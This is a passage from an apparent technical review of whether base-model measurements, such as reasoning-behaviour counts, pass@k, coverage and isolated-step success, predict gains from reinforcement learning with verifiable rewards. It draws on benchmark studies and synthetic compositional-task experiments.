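A behaviour count depends on the prompt, because a base model may not try to answer a question unless the prompt suits it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with different templates, the fixed text placed around each question. The average score was 0.0 with the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero (a reasoning model made by reinforcement learning without SFT), 26.5 with Qwen's own template, and 38.2 with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the most familiar format.

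They also applied reinforcement learning to the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template. Its average score started at 7.9 with the R1 template, 24.2 with Qwen's and 33.1 with none, but could reach around 40 in all three cases given a suitable set of training questions. The gain from reinforcement learning was therefore about 32 points or about 7, depending on the prompt. This makes the gain a poor target for prediction unless everyone measures the starting score with a prompt that suits the model. The final score is more stable, and release decisions depend on it.

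Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, but on mathematics instead of Countdown. They compared the original base model with two versions that had more mathematical pretraining. One was trained on FineMath, and the other was trained on FineMath and then on questions joined to their answers from the NuminaMath-1.5 dataset.

| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
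| With FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With FineMath and NuminaMath | 0.14 | 20.7 |

The version with by far the lowest starting score finished with the highest. Its low starting score was probably due mainly to trouble with the R1 template, which reinforcement learning fixed quickly, rather than to weak mathematics. The same base model stalled in Gandhi's experiment, and in both cases a modest amount of extra training data greatly increased what reinforcement learning could achieve.

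In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with five different instructions, such as to think first, to plan, or to recall relevant knowledge. An instruction to use examples that don't exist had the worst average before training (26.1) and the best afterwards (47.6). The low starting average came from a coding test on which the model scored zero because it produced no readable code. On the other four benchmarks, the same instruction had the highest average both before and after training. The knowledge instruction is a better example of how early scores can mislead, since it was a close second on those four benchmarks before training and last afterwards. The study also applied Gandhi's classifier and found that the five trained models reasoned in noticeably different ways, even though their final averages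 were all between 44 and 48.

The measured frequency of reasoning behaviours also depends on how they are counted. Zeng and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-Math-7B during training with both GPT-4o and a list of words such as "wait", "recheck" and "however". GPT-4o's labels showed a clear rise in reasoning behaviours, but the word count stayed low and nearly flat because the model often checked its work without using any of the listed words. Liu and colleagues also found a false positive, in which a search for "check again" matched an answer that only described a loop over possible values. Model families also favour different phrases, so a single word list would undercount the behaviours in some of them. Llama models often wrote "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate".

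Answer length is an even rougher substitute. The usual algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong answer among its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. Liu and colleagues show that this can make wrong answers longer without improving reasoning. They found the same flaw in several open-source versions of PPO, including the one in verl, the software library used in Gandhi's experiments. Gandhi's controls make it unlikely that length explains the Countdown results, but a study that measured only length would be hard to interpret.

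Liu and colleagues combined a short list of unambiguous phrases with a classifier to reduce errors in counting self-reflection. Nearly all the base models they tested showed some self-reflection on MATH questions, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not reliably make it more accurate. The team sampled 100 answers to each question that sometimes prompted reflection, and for nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This doesn't contradict Gandhi because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a habit could help a model find good solutions during training without helping much afterwards. A model may also reflect more on attempts that are already going badly.

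A direct test of the predictor would be to regress base models' gains from reinforcement learning on how often they show the behaviours, using many models. Gandhi, Liu and Zeng all measured behaviours in several base models, but none of them fitted such a regression. Even Zeng's ten models would be too few. A regression on four behaviours, the initial score and model size has seven coefficients including the intercept, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the error.

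### Inserting "Wait" by rule

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether reflective words themselves improve reasoning by checking if adding more of them raised a base model's score. (This is a different team from both groups of Zhangs in earlier sections.) They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right on 10.0 percent of attempts and the trained model on 19.3 percent.

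The team first measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on a small number of token choices. They let the base model write the answer but used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, which recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Each replacement affects everything the base model writes after it, so a few changes can redirect a whole answer.

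Simple rules for inserting the same kinds of words did much worse.

| Change to the base model | Accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Force "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
| Force "Re", as in "Re-check", at set points | 4.3% |
| Force both | 2.3% |
| Make "Re" more probable without forcing it | 8.5% |
| Use the trained model's tokens where the models disagree | 18.4% |

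Starting answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered about a third of the gain. Every rule that forced reflective words cut accuracy by more than half. The small drop from making "Re" more probable is within the normal variation between runs. Another test forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used "Wait" nearly six times per answer on average.

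Zhang and colleagues also examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Opening words, along with "Wait" and "Re", made up only 2.6 percent. The trained model seems to have learned when pausing is useful, as well as many small choices that no list of reasoning behaviours would include.

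These rules show that a developer can raise the count of a word such as "Wait" nearly at will without making the model any better. A useful measurement would have to judge whether the model checks its work at the right moments, which is much harder to automate than counting. The rules changed the text during generation and involved no further training, so they don't show whether a base model that writes "Wait" more often would gain more from reinforcement learning. They also don't contradict the priming results, since Claude's solutions backtracked where backtracking made sense.

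## How often the base model already succeeds

Reasoning habits are an indirect sign of how a model will respond to RLVR. A more direct measure is the number of correct answers among many sampled from the base model. This number should matter because RLVR reinforces successes that the model produces itself. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can take a model much beyond the problems it already solves occasionally.

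### Why RLVR needs some successes

Most of the studies in this section use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

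and changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The same happens if all eight are right.)

Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct. All G answers fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

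P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one answer is correct | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 6% |

These figures are for a single group. If a training run returns to the problem ten times with groups of 32, it draws 320 answers, which raises the chance in the bottom row to 27 percent even if p stays the same. But p may well rise during training, since practice on easier problems can help with harder ones.

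Small groups don't necessarily limit the final result. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, selected school mathematics problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved at most eight times in 64 attempts. They trained the model on these problems with groups of five answers per problem and with groups of 64. Both runs reached similar accuracy, and the one with smaller groups needed less compute. This makes sense because a fixed number of answers to equally hard problems contains the same expected number of successes, however they are grouped.

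Bansal and colleagues gave a small reward for correct formatting as well as for correct answers, so a group could contain unequal rewards even if every answer in it was wrong. In one run from an early checkpoint, the reward on validation problems reached only 10 percent of the maximum, all of it for formatting.

### Coverage, and how loss can miss it

Pass@k counts successes on a particular set of problems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put the same idea in a more general form. (A different Chen led the Codex paper.) They compare the base model with a reference distribution of answers, such as an expert's answers or the text the model learned from:

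Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ].

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the reference π, and π̂ is the base model. Cov_N is the share of reference answers that the base model makes at least N times less probable than the reference does. It measures what the model fails to cover, despite its name, so lower is better. Suppose the reference is an expert who gives a certain answer 20 percent of the time, and the base model gives it 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio is 200, so the answer counts as uncovered at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

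Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, links coverage to capability. Chen and colleagues prove that with about N samples, the gap between this method's success rate and the reference's is proportional to Cov_N, up to constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

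Loss can fail to reflect coverage because it is an average. A model's loss on whole answers, minus a constant that is the same for every model, is the mean of log(π/π̂) over the reference answers. Cov_N depends only on how many of these logarithms exceed log N.

A hypothetical model A gives every good answer a probability 55 times lower than the reference does. Model B matches the reference on 80 percent of good answers but gives the other 20 percent probabilities about three million times lower. The average log ratio is about 4 for A and 3 for B, so B has the lower loss. B also has better coverage at N = 10, but at N = 100 A covers every good answer and B still misses a fifth of them. A is therefore the better choice for a budget of 100 attempts, despite its higher loss.

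Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to reason about graphs. The models' loss relative to the reference kept improving during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. Loss and coverage predicted the success of best-of-N about equally well when N was small, but coverage was the better predictor when N was large.

The paper's main theorem shows that ordinary pretraining with next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, and that coverage can become good while the loss on whole answers is still poor. That loss adds up small errors over every token, so it tends to grow with the length of the answer. The theorem's bound on Cov_N does not explicitly depend on length, and it gets tighter as N grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, but real models can only approximate that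 distribution.

A developer usually can't calculate Cov_N, because that requires knowing the reference probability of each answer. One exception is when the reference is another language model whose token probabilities are available. Cov_N also averages over all the reference answers. If one answer in 10,000 concerns a dangerous skill, covering none of those answers adds only 0.0001 to a model's Cov_N. It is more practical to sample the model's answers to problems that test the skill.

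### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. For mathematics, they mainly used the models that Zeng, Huang and colleagues had trained for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, comparing each with its base model. Both received the same prompt without worked examples and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

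With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored well above the base models. But the base models' scores rose faster with more attempts, and they overtook the trained models at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Of 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before RLVR and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the 23. The results on code were similar, although that comparison started from an instruction-tuned model. In one block of about 50 programming problems, that model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 after, including only one it had not solved before.

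Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often, but teaches it no fundamentally new ones. To see how this develops during training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for up to 450 steps on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
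|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In the paper's experiments, longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256, but this narrowing isn't as universal as the paper suggests. In its comparison of GRPO with five other algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three matched or narrowly beat it on the Omni-MATH test.

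Their evidence that the trained model's solutions "already exist" in the base model is also weaker than the evidence from the pass@k curves. They took 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model gave these answers low perplexity. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can be low even if the base model is very unlikely to produce a crucial step. If the base model gives one step in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4 percent.

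### Other tasks, earlier checkpoints

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six areas, including logic puzzles and questions about tables. They report that training's effect on pass@k varies with the task, model size, and sampling settings such as temperature. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic puzzle that is probably uncommon in pretraining data, RLVR extended the range of problems each model could solve.

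In a separate experiment with 3,000 problems per area, training in other areas readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance in logic, working with tables and predicting what a program does improved meaningfully only with training in the same area. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR mostly brings out existing skills in subjects the model saw often during pretraining, and is more likely to teach new skills in other subjects. If they are right, the base model's pass@k would be least informative about unfamiliar tasks, which could well include dangerous ones.

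Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation for the narrowing. They attribute it to SFT, which has already shown the model solutions to the same problems before RLVR begins. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried different kinds of post-training on checkpoints from the run. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 percent to about 18 percent and also improved pass@32 substantially. When they applied SFT on worked solutions first, SFT raised pass@32 and RLVR then lowered it slightly.

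This doesn't explain Yue's mathematics results very well, because those models also went straight from pretraining to RLVR. One likely reason is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and a base model that catches up at 200 would still be behind at 32. Another is that Qwen2.5 had far more pretraining, possibly including many worked solutions, so it may have resembled a model after SFT. The Harvard results also look somewhat better than a typical run would, because RLVR sometimes failed on checkpoints trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores for those checkpoints come from the seeds that worked.

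### Answering in time and solving something new

A token limit can make a model look incapable when it is merely slow. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compares 20 released RL-trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems, and splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach.

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability is the part that comes from completed answers being right more often. For example, suppose a model goes from finishing 60 percent of its answers, with half of those correct, to finishing 80 percent, with 55 percent of those correct. Its score rises from 30 to 44 percent. Finishing contributes 0.20 × 0.55, or 11 points, and reliability contributes 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points. Reach is the trained model's score on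 problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. The subtraction is needed because either model can miss a problem eight times by chance.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82 percent of the change. The starting models could often close this gap with a higher limit. On the problems where RLVR had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 44 to 80 percent when the limit was raised to 64,000, compared with 68 percent for the trained models. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics at those limits, reliability added an average of 3.2 points and finishing added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models on the main physics set and did not exceed 2.1 points for any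 model on any of the four problem sets.

Yang also followed up 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. Another 22 did not recur when Yang generated the answers again, and in nine the answers differed only in form. In the remaining three, the trained model had done physics that the starting model hadn't.

This supports Yue's view that RLVR rarely adds new solutions, but it is only partly relevant to forecasts from a base model. The 20 models started from "thinking" models that developers had already trained to reason at length, often on answers from a stronger model. The main physics set also left out problems that another thinking model never solved, which limits how many newly solvable problems the test could reveal. Results on 671 unfiltered problems were similar, though. The practical lesson for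 measuring a base model is to allow long answers and many attempts.

### Does pass@k predict the result?

Comparing models before and after RLVR doesn't show that base models with a higher pass@k end up better. Chen and colleagues cite Yue's paper as evidence that best-of-N performance indicates how well a model will do after RLVR, but Yue's experiments weren't designed to test that. A proper test would apply the same RLVR to many base models and compare their pass@k beforehand with their scores afterwards.

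Bansal and colleagues come closest, plotting each checkpoint's pass@k before RLVR against its pass@k after. They measured the initial pass@k with eight worked examples in the prompt. On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints that started higher generally finished higher. For MATH, they also included checkpoints from two other pretraining runs, one of a four-billion-parameter model and one with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics. The larger model started and finished higher than the original but gained no more from RLVR. The extra tokens increased the gain, so two models with the same pass@k could respond differently to RLVR.

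These results are promising but limited. Bansal and colleagues give no correlation or forecast error, and most of the points are checkpoints from a single pretraining run. Nearly everything about a model improves during such a run, so the number of pretraining tokens might have predicted the outcome just as well. The outcome also depends on the random seed, whose effect no measurement of the checkpoint could predict. Two RLVR runs from the same 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but one made large gains on GSM8K, while the other's pass@1 barely improved and its pass@32 fell.

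Kang and colleagues provide better statistics on a narrower question. They trained copies of the same model with different SFT, varying either the number of examples and passes or the choice of examples, and then applied the same RLVR to every copy. The score after SFT predicted the final score only moderately well, explaining 43 percent of the variance in one set of Llama experiments. More passes through the same SFT data could raise the score after SFT but lower the score after RLVR. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick gains that didn't last.

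Kang and colleagues therefore tried two other predictors: pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per problem, and loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model has begun to memorise its training examples. They fitted a line to half of the fine-tuned copies, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Each cell below gives R-squared, then Spearman's rank correlation.

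| Model and what varied | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of SFT | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.95 |
| Mistral, amount of SFT | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of SFT data | 0.58 / 0.69 | not applicable | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of SFT data | 0.73 / 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Both predictors beat the score after SFT in every comparison. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 0.5" comes from a single cell, the R-squared for held-out loss with Mistral. The largest improvement in rank correlation is 0.28. The R-squared values for Mistral in the second row are quite uncertain, with standard errors of 0.26 for held-out loss and 0.32 for pass@64. Held-out loss doesn't apply in the last two rows because the copies learned from different kinds of examples, so no single held-out set would be fair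 to all of them.

None of these numbers is a forecast from a base model. Kang and colleagues took their measurements after SFT, and the Llama and Mistral models had been instruction-tuned before that. They left the only base model, Qwen3-4B, out of the statistical comparison because its final score hardly changed with the SFT. A developer who wants the strongest possible fine-tuned version for testing can still use the results by making many SFT variants, measuring pass@64 on each, and running RLVR, which takes more compute, on only the best few.

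### Why pass@k is not a ceiling

Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve with one attempt. This bound is far too high to serve as an estimate of the level a model will reach, and the gap varies. After 450 steps of RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 was 79 percent of the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500 but only 41 percent on the Omni-MATH test.

A large-k score is safer to read as a lower bound. When a program can check the answers, as in finding an input that crashes a piece of software, users can draw 256 answers from the base model and keep any correct one. They can therefore reach the model's pass@256 success rate on the day of release, without training it.

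Pass@k fails as an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve, partly because samples are finite. If a base model fails 256 attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the 320 attempts in the earlier example would have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success, which RLVR could then reinforce. Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because pass@k approaches 100 percent for almost any model as k grows, and the bound therefore depends on the k chosen. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. RLVR has also improved models on synthetic tasks where researchers had seen no successes beforehand, as the next section describes.

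Guessable answers distort the measurement in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read its correct responses to the hardest of those left. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and to 24 of 25 among the hardest GSM8K problems it answered correctly.

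Judging whether a solution is valid can be difficult. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the difference between them is correct, and so is the final answer of 73. The method is sound and still shows some mathematical ability, despite the errors. Yue's results on code are more convincing, because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

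The most serious problem for a release decision is that people can train a model on solutions it would never have found. Yue and colleagues themselves show this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its much stronger R1 model. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the base model's throughout the range of k they tested. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on many worked solutions to each problem, about 23 on average, gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than RLVR did. So even if RLVR could never add a solution, a low pass@k would rule out large gains only for people who have no correct solutions to train on, and a stronger model released next year could supply those solutions.

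## Synthetic tasks with known missing skills

A low pass@k doesn't show why a base model fails. The model may lack a skill the problem requires, or it may have all the skills but not combine them. On natural tasks it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows exactly what a model learned in pretraining. Some teams therefore invent small tasks, teach a model some of the skills and withhold others, then test what RL can add.

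### Combining two known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that changed a string of letters. One removed the vowels and another doubled every letter, so applying both to "tiger" gave "ttggrr". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did.

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model answered problems with the definitions in the prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. The team then trained it with RL, rewarding correct final strings. The test problems combined functions that the RL problems had not used.

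RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90 percent, but accuracy on combinations of three or more stayed near zero. RL on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5 percent to about 30 percent, and on combinations of four from 1 percent to 15 percent. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same kind of paired problems never raised its accuracy on combinations of three above 2.6 percent.

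The starting model didn't catch up with the RL-trained model on hard problems when both were given more attempts. On combinations of five functions, a model trained by RL on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Yue's base models did catch up on mathematics, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because Yue tested them on problems they could already solve in enough attempts.

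The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game from Gandhi's experiments. A model that had learned the string functions and basic Countdown arithmetic solved about 17 percent of problems with three numbers. RL on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35 percent, even though it included no Countdown problems. A model that received the same RL but had never learned Countdown arithmetic failed completely. This complicates forecasting, because training on other tasks may improve a model's performance on the task a developer is worried about.

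However, the model already solved 5 percent of the combinations of three at the start, and presumably more of the pairs used for training. Even at a 5 percent success rate, a group of 16 answers, the size used in these runs, contains at least one correct answer 56 percent of the time.

RL did much worse in some studies where it started with longer combinations. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. RL on problems with three to five linked parts achieved nothing unless the earlier SFT had included two-part problems. They note the tension with Yuan's result. One possible explanation is that their RL data contained no two-part problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Supervised training on combinations reached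 about 40 percent, and RL then raised that to about 50 percent.

Problem difficulty may not be the only factor. Ma and Anand (2026, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*) studied four models that wrote small programs and found that RL never extended the depth of combination beyond what SFT had taught.

### Training just beyond current ability

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes experiments that varied the difficulty directly. (This Zhang and this Yue are not the ones cited in earlier sections.) The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems, set in a zoo, a school or a film festival. The pretraining problems took two to ten operations to solve. An answer counted as correct only if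 every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with two to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. The team calls problems with 11 to 14 operations the edge of competence because the pretrained model could solve some of them in 128 attempts. RL on these problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on problems of the same length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved.

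When RL used only problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward stalled. A developer who tried RL only on the hardest problems might conclude that the model could not learn to solve them, even though training on somewhat easier problems would have enabled it to solve many of them.

The gain from RL also depended on how many of the pretraining problems were hard. The gain was largest when about a fifth of the pretraining data came from the top of the difficulty range, where it exceeded 22 points of pass@128 on the longest problems. With much more hard data, the model had less left to gain, but its final performance kept rising. The final score would therefore be easier to predict from the pretraining data than the gain would. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the final score was likewise easier to predict from base scores than the gain was.

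In another experiment, pretraining covered zoo problems of every length but only two-operation school problems. When the school problems made up 1 percent of the data, RL on both settings taught the model to solve school problems with up to 20 operations. At 0.1 percent, RL failed. But when the school problems included long ones, 0.1 percent was enough for RL on zoo problems alone to improve performance on school problems. A developer who filters a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data therefore might not be able to rely on a threshold like this to ensure that too little remains for RL to build on.

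Someone with the weights could also add missing material through mid-training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at equal compute, converting RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T = (5/3) · N · r · L,

where N is the number of RL problems, r the number of attempts per problem and L the maximum length in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, one RL problem costs as much as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Splitting the budget between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, although with larger budgets RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on them.

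### Two operations on five digits

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* attempts to predict the effect of RL from two measurements made beforehand. One is full-solution success, which is pass@k at the largest k the forecaster can afford. The other is success on isolated steps. The forecaster splits a known solution into steps, gives the model the correct state before each one, names the operation and records how often the model carries it out. The score for a problem x is

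c(x) = min over j of qⱼ(x),

where qⱼ is the probability of getting step j right. The minimum makes sense because one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution. Qu calls this score atomic primitive coverage, which is different from the coverage of good answers in the coverage principle.

The two measurements give four possible combinations:

| Full solutions | Isolated steps | Name | Expected effect of RL |
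|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | Amplification | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Rarely succeed | Succeed | Composition-limited | Can teach the combination if the model finds some successes |
| Rarely succeed | Fail | Acquisition-limited | Probably fails until other training supplies the missing step |
| Succeed | Fail | Diagnostic mismatch | No forecast, because the steps or the tests may be wrong |

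The boundaries depend on the RL algorithm and the number of samples, and Qu has no principled way of setting them.

The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 58214 gives 82145, and applying G to the result gives 12145. Each problem has two to four operations and includes both F and G. The model gets a reward only if every intermediate string is correct.

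Qu used SFT to make six checkpoints of each of three small models. M1 learned only F. M2 learned F and G but never saw them mixed. The other four started from M1 or M2 and trained on 100 or 300 mixed sequences. Each checkpoint made 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out problems, then went through the same GRPO training three times. Each model's column in the table shows pass@64 before RL, then average pass@1 after RL.

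| Version | F alone | G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100% | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| M1 + 100 examples | 99–100% | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| M1 + 300 examples | 95–100% | 0–1% | 3.3 → 17.2% | 2.0 → 23.4% | 9.3 → 39.9% |
| M2 | 100% | 100% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| M2 + 100 examples | 100% | 100% | 18.0 → 45.2% | 63.3 → 97.9% | 7.3 → 31.1% |
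| M2 + 300 examples | 100% | 100% | 89.3 → 98.8% | 98.7 → 98.9% | 53.3 → 86.8% |

The M2 versions carried out both operations almost perfectly but solved none of the problems, so mistakes within steps can't have been the only problem. The two Qwen models still solved none after RL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) similarly found, using an artificial grammar, that RL could build complete procedures out of short, weakly learned chains of steps, but only if the model had some exposure to such chains and not just to the individual rules.

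Full-solution success predicted improvement well. All nine versions that solved at least one held-out problem improved under RL, and eight of the nine that solved none stayed at zero. Predicting improvement whenever a version solves at least one problem is therefore right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for predicting it whenever a version can do both isolated steps.

Testing only the isolated steps would also have led a developer to conclude wrongly that M1 with 300 mixed examples lacked a necessary skill. The model almost never carried out G in isolation, but it sometimes used G correctly inside a sequence, and RL raised its accuracy to between 17 and 40 percent.

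These results are further evidence against treating pass@k as an upper bound. In all nine versions with some initial success, pass@1 after RL was higher than pass@64 before it.

### Zero successes in 9,600 attempts

The exception was Gemma's M2, which went from no observed successes to 47.6 percent. Before RL, it made 64 attempts at each of 150 problems, or 9,600 in total. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^9,600, which falls to 5 percent when p is about one in 3,200. The result is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any average success rate up to about that level. This bound holds for the average over these 150 problems even if some are harder than others, but it extends to other problems only if we treat the 150 as a random sample of them.

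Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. That is at least 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or about 0.005 percent. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the held-out problems would produce 0.45 successes on average, and the chance of none is e^(−0.45), or 64 percent. Zero was therefore the most likely result on the held-out problems, even though RL had some successes to reinforce on the training problems.

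This calculation assumes that the training and held-out problems are equally hard on average, that attempts are independent and that Gemma solved each of the six problems only once. The last assumption doesn't matter much. Without it, the chance that none of 150 similar problems would have a success within 64 attempts is still 64 percent (0.997^150), since 0.3 percent of training problems had one. Because six is a small count, the chance could be anywhere from about 38 to 85 percent.

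Detecting such a rare success with 95 percent probability would take about 64,000 attempts, nearly seven times as many as the held-out test used. An RL run with 256 answers per update, as in Yuan's runs, would draw 38,400 answers over 150 updates and produce 1.8 successes on average if the success rate stayed the same. About one such run in six would produce no successes and learn nothing.

Chance may also have affected Gemma's 47.6 percent, which is an average over three runs. Average pass@64 after RL was only 50.0 percent, so extra attempts hardly helped. Either the trained models reliably solved about half the problems and never solved the rest, or Gemma learned the task in some runs but not in others.

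The rare successes are a plausible explanation, but Qu found them only after seeing Gemma improve and reports the check only for Gemma. The Qwen models may have had no successes on the training problems, or a few that RL failed to build on.

### When nobody knows the component skills

Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that isolated-step success improves predictions based on full-solution success. The table offers only weak evidence that it does. Among the nine versions with no initial successes, the six that couldn't do G stayed at zero, while one of the three that could do both steps improved. But a single improvement assigned at random among the nine would fall in that group of three a third of the time.

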